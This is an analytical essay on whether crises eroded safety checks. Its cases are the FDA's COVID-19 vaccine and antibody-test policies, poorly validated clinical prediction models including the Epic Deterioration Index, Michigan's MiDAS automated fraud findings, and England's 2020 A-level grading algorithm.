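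Making doses early risks money but does not expose the public to an untested product, because the manufacturer throws the doses away if the vaccine fails. Overlapping the trials does put volunteers at some risk, because thousands of them receive a vaccine that researchers have observed for only a few months.

The American government took on much of the financial risk through its Operation Warp Speed programme. It committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine, for development and the first 100 million doses, before the large trial had produced a result. It also committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, whose vaccine the FDA never authorised. Pfizer paid for its own share of development, but the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if they were authorised and delivered.

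This arrangement removed one of the pressures that lead companies to neglect safety. Moderna did not need early sales to pay for its trial, whereas a small antibody-test company earned nothing until it sold tests. Vaccine makers also depended on public confidence. *Easing Medical Device Regulatory Oversight* notes that vaccine makers urged the FDA to keep its usual rigour, and that test makers showed no similar concern.

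### The evidence in December 2020

The two large trials both began on 27 July. About 44,000 people joined Pfizer's and about 30,000 joined Moderna's. In each trial, half received the vaccine and half a placebo, and neither the participants nor their doctors knew which.

Pfizer counted 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, starting a week after the second dose. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). Moderna counted 11 cases in its vaccine group and 185 in its placebo group, which gives 94%. The FDA had asked for at least 50% efficacy. The trials produced results within months partly because so many Americans were catching the virus.

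The FDA's most important decision, announced in October, was to ask for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, which means that half of the trial participants had to reach two months. It reasoned that most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The FDA published the rule despite resistance from the White House, which objected because the rule made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible.

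On 20 November, Pfizer asked the FDA to authorise its vaccine. The FDA analysed the trial data itself and put the application to a public meeting of outside experts, who voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer's review took three weeks, compared with six to ten months for an ordinary review, but the reviewers had been reading parts of the evidence since the autumn.

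Nobody yet knew how long protection would last, because few people had been in the trials for more than about four months. The trials had mainly counted people who became ill, so they provided little evidence on whether vaccinated people could still pass the virus on. There were hardly any data on pregnant women or people with weak immune systems, and too few on children for the FDA to authorise either vaccine for anyone under 16. The trials also could not show how well the vaccines would work against new variants. It was hard to justify refusing the vaccine to volunteers in the placebo group, but once companies began to offer it to them, they lost the best comparison for answering some of these questions.

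### Side effects too rare for the trials to find

The FDA authorised a third vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, on 27 February 2021, after a trial of about 44,000 people. On 13 April the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause in its use. Six women among the roughly 6.8 million people who had received it had developed a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets, and one had died. The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Vaccination resumed ten days later with a warning. By the spring of 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases, or about three per million doses, and nine of those people had died. The FDA then restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take a different one.

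A longer trial would probably not have found this problem, because too few people were vaccinated. If a side effect has probability *p*, the chance that it does not occur in *n* vaccinated people is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires an *n* of about 3/*p*. At three cases per million, that is about a million vaccinated people, and Johnson & Johnson's trial had about 22,000. One of them did develop a clot of this kind, and the company paused the trial in October 2020. Investigators found no clear link to the vaccine, and a single case was not enough to show a pattern.

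Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines was more common, but occurred mainly in young men. Israeli doctors noticed it in the spring of 2021, and the FDA added a warning in June. By then, the CDC had received about 41 reports per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, and most patients recovered quickly. A trial would have needed about 73,000 vaccinated males of that age to be fairly sure of seeing at least one case.

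Detecting either side effect depended far more on the number of people observed than on the length of follow-up. Both usually appear within weeks of a dose, so observing the same volunteers for another four months would probably not have revealed either one. Only monitoring after release could include enough people, so it is a necessary part of testing a vaccine even in normal times, when a company has years to run its trials.

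### Was emergency authorisation too slow?

Some critics think the FDA should have taken more risks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes this argument about rapid home tests, which detect proteins from the virus within minutes. About two years into the pandemic, Britain had more than 150 of these tests on sale and the United States had 16. At the peak of the delta wave in 2021, Americans could choose from only three.

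IFP blames the FDA's demand for clinical trials that compared rapid tests with PCR tests, the most sensitive laboratory method. A PCR test can detect traces of virus in someone who is no longer infectious, so a rapid test can miss that person and still find people who might infect others. IFP also points out that a company cannot run a trial until there are enough patients, by which time the outbreak is under way. IFP would let the FDA authorise a test based on laboratory evidence that it can detect a realistic amount of virus, publish comparable accuracy figures, and remove the weakest products once better ones are plentiful.

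The antibody tests raise doubts about the last step of this plan. The FDA had the power to remove bad tests in 2020, but it took months to use it and never recalled the ones that clinics already had. The tests are not a direct argument against the plan, however, because IFP would keep a check before sale.

Vaccine authorisation may also have been slower than necessary. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. According to CNN's *February 13 coronavirus news* (2021), 248,148 Americans died of COVID-19 in the hundred days after 3 November, or about 2,500 a day. An earlier start would probably have saved some lives, though not 2,500 for each day gained, because the first shipments covered only a few million people and protection took weeks to develop. But the public review may have persuaded more people to accept the vaccine, and nobody has a good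 way of measuring how many.

### Which checks did the FDA drop?

The two products differed most in what happened before they went on sale.

| | Antibody tests under the March policy | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | By the company, with no required level of accuracy | Placebo trials with 30,000 or more people |
| Independent review | None required | FDA analysis and a public meeting of outside experts |
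| Monitoring after release | No record of how many tests companies had distributed | Reports of side effects and searches of medical records |
| First major correction | Stricter rules after 49 days, but no recalls | Pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after 45 days |

The FDA took about as long to change its antibody test policy as it took to pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But the blood clots that prompted the pause had affected roughly one vaccinated person in a million, while some antibody tests gave false positives to one uninfected person in ten. An error that common should have been noticed within days, and a laboratory with a hundred stored blood samples could have found it before the tests went on sale. The pause stopped most use of the vaccine almost immediately, whereas sales of unreviewed antibody tests continued.

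For vaccines, the companies and the FDA mostly rearranged the usual steps. The main cut was to follow-up, from the roughly six months that the FDA wants for full approval to a median of two. With thousands of people dying every day, the harm from delay easily justified the shorter test, and diligence did not erode. Pfizer supplied the longer follow-up before it won full approval in August 2021.

The antibody policy counts as a brief erosion of safety checks, because the FDA dropped independent review of a product that few people needed urgently. No treatment for COVID-19 patients depended on knowing whether they had antibodies, and a few well-checked tests would have been enough for surveys. In February, the FDA had insisted on reviewing diagnostic tests, for which delay was far more harmful. Its officials correctly saw that antibody tests were not meant for diagnosis, but they did not foresee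 that people would use the results to decide whether they were safe from infection.

The FDA restored review for commercial antibody tests within two months. Rules for tests that laboratories develop themselves changed more often. In August 2020 the health department ruled that the FDA could not require review of these tests without formal rule-making. By November 2021 the FDA again expected new COVID-19 tests of every kind to be authorised first, according to its *Agency Details Test Priorities and Takes Steps Regarding the Appropriate Oversight*.

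Two products are not enough to show which difference mattered most. The FDA had only a handful of vaccines to review, all from companies with large budgets or government money. By early May it had more than 200 antibody tests under review, and it could not have given each one the attention it gave Pfizer's vaccine. A central laboratory could have checked the tests much more cheaply. The National Cancer Institute eventually did so with a panel of 110 blood samples, but by 4 May it had sent the FDA results for only 13 kits. Shuren and Stenzel recommended setting up such a laboratory before the next outbreak. It would still have to wait for blood samples from the first patients, but its staff and procedures could be ready.

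## AI tools in hospitals during COVID-19

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers published hundreds of computer models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting which patients would become seriously ill. They tested nearly all of these models badly, but the models could do harm only if hospitals used them. The Epic Deterioration Index, the tool American hospitals used most widely, was older than the pandemic. Nobody outside Epic had published an evaluation of it before 2020, so haste only partly explains the flaws in its testing.

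### Hundreds of models, very few of them sound

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models for diagnosing covid-19 and predicting its course as they appeared, and was updated for two years. The review had found 66 models by 7 April 2020. It rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none. A high risk of bias means that flaws in the data or the testing probably made a model look more accurate than it would be in practice, though the model may still be useful.

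The final update covers studies up to February 2021 and includes 731 new models or evaluations of existing ones. By then hospitals had enough virus tests, so Wynants and colleagues focused on the 606 entries on predicting who would fall ill or how patients would fare. They rated 545 of these (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 (5%) at low risk. They judged eight models accurate enough to deserve further testing.

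The most common fault was too little data. Half of the models were built from datasets of 414 patients or fewer, typically including about 74 who had died or deteriorated. When a model can draw on dozens of measurements, some will match those 74 patients only by chance and will not match other patients. Researchers can detect this by testing the model on new patients, but they had done no such check for 16% of the entries.

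In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 319 were relevant. They excluded 258 of those, mostly because the papers left out details needed to reproduce the work. The excluded papers were not necessarily worse science, and some had appeared in leading journals. The team examined the remaining 61 closely (62 in the version published in 2021) and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

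### How a useless model can score well

Researchers normally train a model on one set of images and test it on another. If some images are in both sets, the model can score well on the test by recognising them. Suppose 60 of 100 test images were also in the training data. A model that gets all 60 right, and 70% of the other 40, will score 88%, although its accuracy on new patients is 70%.

Researchers kept combining public collections of images and releasing them under new names, so a model could be tested on the same images it was trained on. Roberts and colleagues found one team that claimed to have tested its model on independent data, but the test collection contained both of the collections used for training.

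Models can also learn the wrong thing when the images of sick and healthy people come from different places. In 16 of the 61 papers, the comparison group came from a well-known collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could separate the two groups by recognising a child's chest, without learning anything about the virus.

X-rays contain a lot of information about their source. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team blanked out the lungs and trained a model on the rest of each image. The team measured accuracy by the *AUROC*, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model identified which collection an image came from with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and predicted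 COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

### What hospitals actually used

Between January and April 2021, the journalist Elise Reuter asked 80 American hospitals which tools they had used in the pandemic. *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that 26 replied and that 12 of those had used machine learning or automated decision systems. The survey had too few replies to show how common such tools were nationally, but it does show what hospitals used them for. When tests were scarce, for example, the Cleveland Clinic built a model from the records of more than 11,000 patients to predict who would test positive.

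Several large hospital systems became more careful during the crisis and decided against such tools. Duke Health's data chief, Erich Huang, told Reuters that a model suited to one month's conditions might not suit the next month's. Stanford built its own model to predict which patients would need a ventilator, spent several months checking it with a Utah hospital group, and shelved it as cases fell.

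According to KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*, researchers at the University of California San Diego had been working for 18 months on a program that marks possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. When the virus arrived, they put it into use in two weeks. Doctors reported that it influenced their decisions about a third of the time, but the hospital had not yet published data on how well it worked.

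### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic sells electronic record systems to hospitals and had about 41% of the American inpatient market in 2025. Its Deterioration Index combines routine information such as age, pulse, oxygen levels and blood tests into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. A high score is supposed to warn staff that a patient may soon need intensive care. The index uses a form of logistic regression, which is simple by today's AI standards.

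Epic released its deterioration index in 2017, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023). Hundreds of hospitals were using it before the pandemic. Epic had trained and tested it on more than 100,000 hospital stays from 2012 to 2016, so none of the patients had COVID-19.

By late April 2020, dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients, as the health news site STAT reported in *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020). Normally a hospital would have tried the index on hundreds of its own patients and adjusted it before changing how staff worked, but some hospitals were squeezing months or years of checking into a couple of weeks.

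Parkview Health, a group of nine hospitals in Indiana and Ohio, found in data on nearly 100 cases that 75% of patients with scores between 38 and 55 eventually went to intensive care. Its doctors began using that range to decide whom to watch closely or transfer, though the evidence was thin. If that 75% were 15 of 20 patients, for instance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Parkview's medical informatics chief acknowledged that nobody yet had enough cases for a statistically valid test.

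Epic told KFF Health News that it had validated the index with data from more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients at 21 organisations. But in its statement of 18 May, Epic (2020) gave those figures as the number of patients and organisations using the index, and based its claim of accuracy on a study at six health systems. In another Epic press release, *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, a doctor said that the tool was "helping save lives". Karandeep Singh, who helped to evaluate it at the University of Michigan, told STAT that without a trial nobody could say whether it was saving lives.

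### What the later tests found

*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), the Michigan team's study, covered 392 hospital stays for COVID-19 between March and May 2020, of which 103 ended in intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The index had an AUROC of 0.79. At a high threshold, it flagged 14% of patients, and about three-quarters of those deteriorated, usually with a day's warning. But at the same threshold, it missed 61% of the patients who deteriorated.

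Michigan had also hoped to use low scores to choose patients for a field hospital with less equipment. The team found that about one in ten patients with consistently low scores still deteriorated, and Singh told Reuter that the scores were not good enough to base a decision on. Michigan never had to open the field hospital, so it never had to decide whether to use the scores anyway.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of the index. The average AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic had reported. In a larger Michigan study, the index was as accurate for COVID-19 patients as for other patients, with an AUROC of 0.80. In a different study of 500 COVID-19 patients, however, the AUROC was only 0.63. Hospitals that assumed the index would work for a new disease were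 therefore right in some places and wrong in others, and they had to test it to find out.

The scores are also harder to use than an average of 0.79 suggests. Byrd and colleagues tested the index at eight hospitals in the American Midwest in early 2021. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of only 0.685. At a threshold that caught half of the cases, staff would have had to check 48 high scores to find one that correctly warned of deterioration within 12 hours. Epic changed its evaluation method in late 2022 and then reported an average of 0.71 instead of 0.80.

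Hospitals had a simpler option in the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a public formula that a nurse can work out without a computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on about 363,000 stays at seven hospitals. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829 and the Epic index 0.808. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS gave a median of eight hours' warning and the Epic index one hour. eCART had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. Edelson works for AgileMD, which sells eCART, so there is reason for caution about that result, but less so about the comparison between NEWS and the Epic index.

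The index may still help patients when a hospital introduces it carefully. Stanford was not using AI to manage COVID-19 patients in spring 2020. The hospital first tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients, then gradually introduced alerts in four wards from January 2021. When a score reached 65, the nurse and doctor met to go through a checklist.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose highest score was just above 65 with patients just below it. The two groups should have been about equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group triggered the alert. Emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests were 10.4 percentage points less common in that group, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. There was no detectable difference in deaths.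 The checklist and the meeting may have contributed as much to the reduction as the score did.

### Was it reasonable to use the index so soon?

A hospital that expected three times as many patients as it had beds couldn't spend a year validating the index. It was already installed, it was easy to apply to new patients, and doctors could overrule it. These are good reasons to shorten testing but weaker reasons to skip it, because a hospital can check a score quickly and without risk by running it in the background.

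The hospitals that Byrd and colleagues studied switched the index on in 2020 but did not show the scores to staff. Michigan evaluated the index on 200 patients by late April, while it was still admitting large numbers of patients. Delay was therefore not so harmful that hospitals had to act without any evidence.

Hospitals that used the index as one input among several, and checked it on their own patients as they went, probably did not weaken their safety checks. Hospitals that based transfers or staffing on the scores without a local check more likely did, especially since they could have used NEWS instead. The physician and researcher Eric Topol called the use of the index before validation "pandemic exceptionalism". But nobody has measured how many hospitals skipped a local check or whether this harmed patients.

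### Were the faults new?

Roberts and colleagues blamed the pandemic's urgency for many of the faults they found. If urgency was the main cause, we would expect medical AI from before 2020 to have been clearly better tested.

Even before the pandemic, few studies of AI for medical images tested their models on data from another source. In 2019 a South Korean team led by Dong Wook Kim examined 516 such studies published in 2018 and found that only 6% had done so. In Roberts and colleagues' review of pandemic research, 12 of the 61 papers had, or 20%. That comparison favors the pandemic research, because the 61 were the best-documented papers. But even if none of the 258 rejected papers had included such a test, the share would still be 4%, not far below the figure for 2018.

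Researchers also knew before the pandemic that a model could learn to recognize where an image came from instead of the disease. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from several American hospital systems. It could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly, which helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was far more common at one of them. The model was less accurate on X-rays from elsewhere.

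The pandemic does not seem to explain the weak checks on Epic's other products either. Its original model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had nothing to do with COVID-19. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but Patel and colleagues found an average of 0.65 in independent tests. Hospitals had used the Deterioration Index for about three years before the pandemic prompted its first published independent evaluation.

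The crisis still made some things worse. In March 2020 there were very few scans of COVID-19 patients, so researchers used whatever they could find, including X-rays of toddlers, because of scarcity as much as carelessness. The pandemic also greatly increased the number of weak models and shortened local checks at some hospitals from months to weeks. But most of the entries in Wynants and colleagues' final update had not been in earlier versions, and they came from a time when hospitals had treated millions of patients. The share at high risk of bias was still 90%, which looks more like the field's ordinary standard than the effect of an emergency.

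### The FDA's temporary rules and what replaced them

The FDA relaxed its rules for some medical software. In April 2020 it let companies make limited changes to imaging products it had already cleared, including some software for analysing scans, without applying again, as long as the changes did not create undue risk. Another temporary policy let companies release low-risk digital treatments for psychiatric conditions such as depression without the usual application. The imaging policy was more cautious than the one for antibody tests because the FDA had already reviewed the products it applied to.

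Both policies ended in November 2023, 180 days after the public health emergency ended. Companies that had applied for ordinary clearance by then could keep selling their products while the FDA decided. But in October 2023 the FDA adopted a lasting version of its relaxed pandemic policy on remote patient monitoring devices, such as thermometers and pulse oximeters. This version lets companies make certain changes to the devices without a new application.

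These policies mattered little for the Deterioration Index, because hospitals had adopted it without FDA clearance long before. In Reuter's survey, none of the models that hospitals had built themselves had FDA clearance, and most of the tools they had bought also lacked it. In practice, the FDA had no check on these tools to suspend in 2020.

In 2022 the FDA stated that software that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating is a medical device and needs FDA review. Edelson and colleagues report that by October 2024 the agency had cleared only two general early warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index. It had not formally vetted the Epic index, the most widely available early warning score.

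American rules have since tightened and then begun to loosen. From January 2025, companies that sell certified record systems had to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested the predictive tools they supply. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping that requirement, and in January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to leave more decision-support software outside its review. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues found that the accuracy of Epic's tools varied so much between hospitals that each should test them on its own patients before using them.

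## Automated fraud findings in Michigan and exam grades in England

A doctor can ignore a deterioration score, but between 2013 and 2015 Michigan's software accused unemployed people of fraud, set their fines and started collecting them, often before any official had looked at the case. In England in August 2020, a statistical model lowered about two in five of the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. Michigan took almost four years to build its system, after a decade of losses in its benefit fund. England had only five months, during the pandemic, but it withdrew the grades within days, while Michigan's claimants waited years for redress.

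### Michigan's empty benefit fund

American states pay unemployment benefits from a fund that employers' taxes are supposed to fill in good years. Sefton (2011), in *Unemployment Compensation in Michigan*, reports that Michigan's fund held about $3.0 billion in 2000. From 2001 the state paid out more than it collected every year, so the fund was in trouble well before the recession, and in 2008 the money ran out. Wolf and Holland (2011), in *Unemployment Insurance Interest Liability*, note that the state had cut the tax base and raised the maximum benefit soon after the fund's peak.

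The recession made the trouble much worse. In one week of January 2009, the state received nearly 400,000 claims. Its debt to the federal government rose from $135 million at the end of 2007 to $3.7 billion at the end of 2010. The federal government waived interest until 2011, when Michigan owed about $106 million in interest that it could not legally pay from the benefit fund. In March 2011, a new state law cut the maximum period of benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set up a separate fund for fraud penalties.

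The unemployment agency was also running on a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). In January 2010 the state hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to manage the replacement. It gave the software contract to FAST Enterprises in August 2011, and the new system, MiDAS, launched in October 2013. CSG's contract doubled from $9.2 million in January 2012 to $18.4 million two years later, according to the Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *Change Notice No. 11 to Contract No. 071B0200123* (2014).

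*Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*, a case study of FAST's work, credits the system with better efficiency despite a smaller workforce. Weekly claims had fallen to about 110,000 by September 2011, so some staff cuts were reasonable. But the case study also reports that one kind of decision, which covers matters such as why a person left a job, increased by 105%, so the agency had fewer people to check many more of these decisions.

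### From a mismatch to a fine

MiDAS used fixed decision trees, according to a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The judge called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

MiDAS first looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online contact had 10 days to answer, and the rest had 14. If the claimant did not answer, the decision tree required a finding of deliberate fraud. Some answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also wrote that the error was unintentional. The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

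MiDAS then issued the notices, usually at night. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the case its name, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which MiDAS demanded payment and arranged to seize their tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

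Many of the mismatches arose because the agency sometimes spread a claimant's wages evenly across a quarter. It did this because employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, the $7,800 total comes to $600 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $600 in each week of unemployment. Averaged wages were behind 72% of the findings the agency had reversed in cases where staff had been involved, according to its May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another fault, in which MiDAS failed to import data properly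 and accused people without all the information it needed.

CSG shares some of the blame. It had recommended the averaging for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But it also advised that the software only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire explain the accusation and make clear that answering was required. The agency adopted neither safeguard.

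### How many findings were wrong?

The published error rates for MiDAS measure different things. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93% of those the state had checked so far were wrong. The state had checked 22,427 cases by then, according to the Associated Press (2017). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a rate of 92%, based on the state auditor's finding that 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this is not an error rate for all findings.

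The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count. It covers 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The computer alone decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, an investigator worked on the case after the computer opened it, and reviewers reversed 44% of those findings.

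That makes about 44,000 reversed findings. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people MiDAS wrongly accused at about 40,000, while *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) gives more than 34,000. The second number matches 85% of 40,195, which suggests it counts cases decided by computer. The review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case. If the wrong findings were spread evenly among them, about 35,000 people were wrongly accused.

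"Wrong" here means that the finding of fraud was mistaken. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. They would still have had to repay the money, but would not have owed the fraud penalty of up to four times that amount.

Human review does not guarantee accurate findings. Staff who worked on a case could apply the same decision trees as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud. Their findings were wrong less often than the computer's, perhaps partly because they handled different cases, but 44% were still wrong. Even a small trial before the launch would have exposed the software's high error rate. If experienced examiners had independently decided 20 of the computer's cases, an error rate of 85% would have produced about 17 disagreements.

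### Nine years to a settlement

The right of appeal did not reliably protect people. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and appealed on time. The agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, before it had properly considered his evidence, and did not accept until September that he had done nothing wrong and owed nothing. Other people missed the deadline because they had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had begun to grow shortly before MiDAS launched.

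The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff had warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. According to a 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he had advised against the decision trees earlier and been ignored, though as a defendant he had an interest in saying so. In November 2015 the federal Department of Labor found that automated fraud decisions broke federal rules, which the agency disputed.

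The state agreed to stop collecting money on the automated findings and to review them, which ended a first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. By August 2017 it was refunding $20.8 million. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on mismatches identified by a computer.

Compensation took longer. Bauserman sued in state court in 2015, and the state argued for years that he could not claim damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that he could. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and claimants got their settlement in 2024.

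The federal case went less well for claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, an appeals court decided in June 2023 that two of the agency's leaders were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. The agency had sent notices to all four and took no money from them until months or years later. The judges did not decide whether the notices satisfied the Constitution.

### Did the recession cause the failure?

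The recession probably did not cause the state to replace its mainframe, which was decades old. The state said it undertook the project because of the limits of its mix of ageing systems. The heavy load of claims may have brought the decision forward, but the 45 months between CSG's contract and the launch left plenty of time for testing. By the launch, the recession had been over for more than four years.

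Money may have influenced what the agency built. By September 2011, when the state owed $3.2 billion, the project had grown to include fraud-detection software and the fraud provisions of that year's benefit law. The agency also gained from penalties, and MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. This is a reason to suspect a financial motive, but fines could not have rescued the benefit fund, since even $102.5 million is less than 3% of the debt's $3.9 billion peak. A new governor had also taken office in January 2011, and that administration might have introduced stricter rules even without the debt.

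Whatever the motive, delay would have done little harm. If an examiner had taken another month over each case, the state would have recovered real overpayments a month later. Dropping human review was therefore an erosion of diligence, but the evidence that the recession caused it is weak.

### Grades without exams

England's case began with a real emergency. On 18 March 2020 the government announced that it would close schools to most pupils and cancel that summer's exams. Universities still needed grades by August. Ministers told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the overall spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told members of parliament that its first choice had been to hold exams with pupils spaced apart.

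For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked all the students from strongest to weakest. Teachers tend to be generous. Their A-level grades would have put about 38% of entries at A or A*, the top two grades, compared with 25% in 2019. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' ranking in larger classes but replaced their grades with a forecast for the school:

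*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*P* is the share of a school's students in a subject who should get a particular grade, and *C* is the share who got it there over the previous three years. The rest of the formula adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. Here *q* is the share predicted from national data and this year's students' exam results at age 16, and *p* is the same prediction for the earlier students. Some students had no earlier results on record, and *r* is the share who did.

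In a hypothetical class of 20 students, the students' earlier results are all on record (*r* = 1) and are a little better than those of previous classes.

| Grade | School's past share (*C*) | Adjustment (*q* − *p*) | Forecast (*P*) | Places in a class of 20 | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | +5 | 15% | 3 | 6 |
| B | 30% | +5 | 35% | 7 | 8 |
| C | 40% | −5 | 35% | 7 | 5 |
| D | 20% | −5 | 15% | 3 | 1 |

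The three students at the top of the ranking get an A, the next seven a B, and so on down. The student ranked fourth drops from an A to a B because the school has only three As to give. Nine of the 20 students end up below their teachers' grade. The real model also adjusted the boundaries between grades nationally, but students' grades depended mostly on the ranking and the school's record.

The top student in this class could not get an A*, however good their work, because nobody at the school had earned one in the past three years and the forecast included none. The forecast might be perfectly accurate for the class as a whole and still be wrong for several students.

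The method is unreliable in small classes. If a school has had only four Latin students a year, one unusual student changes the past results a lot, and a forecast that 15% will get an A means little when each student is 25% of the class. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades unchanged where an average of current and past entries was five or fewer. Between five and 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the method's results, giving the teachers' grades less weight in larger classes.

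This made statistical sense, but the result was unfair. Students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' generous grades, while students in large classes did not. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, by 2.0 at comprehensives (ordinary state secondary schools) and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach very large classes.

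### What Ofqual tested and published

Ofqual did a lot of testing in the time it had, comparing several versions of the model by using each to predict grades from 2019, when students had sat exams. In most of the large A-level subjects, the chosen version predicted the exact grade for roughly half to two-thirds of students and was one grade out for most of the others. Exam grades are not perfectly reliable either. Ofqual had earlier estimated that the chance of a student getting the grade a senior examiner would have given ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature.

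But teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual had to test the model using the order of the students' actual exam marks. The test therefore assumed that every teacher would rank a class perfectly, so the model must have been less accurate in 2020 than in the test.

Outsiders had little chance to point this out. Ofqual consulted the public on the general approach in April. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts in the spring, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. In July Ofqual outlined the model, and a parliamentary committee asked it to publish the model immediately. The full technical report, more than 300 pages long, came out on 13 August, the day students received their results.

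There was some justification for keeping the grading formula secret at first, because teachers who knew it might have tried to game it. That reason no longer applied by mid-June, when schools had submitted their grades. Publishing the model then would not have delayed the results, so the lack of independent review was an erosion of diligence, unlike the rushed timetable.

More review might not have fixed the model, because no test could show how a particular student would have done in an exam that never happened. But outside experts could have warned ministers how many individual injustices the policy would produce, and the government would have had two months to choose something else.

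### Withdrawal after four days

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, or about 280,000, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Many students lost university places that morning.

Students could not appeal simply because they thought they deserved a better grade. A school could appeal for them if Ofqual or an exam board had used the wrong data, or if the school could show that its past results were a poor guide to that year's class. Two days before the results, the government promised that students could also appeal using their practice exam marks. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and suspended them the same day.

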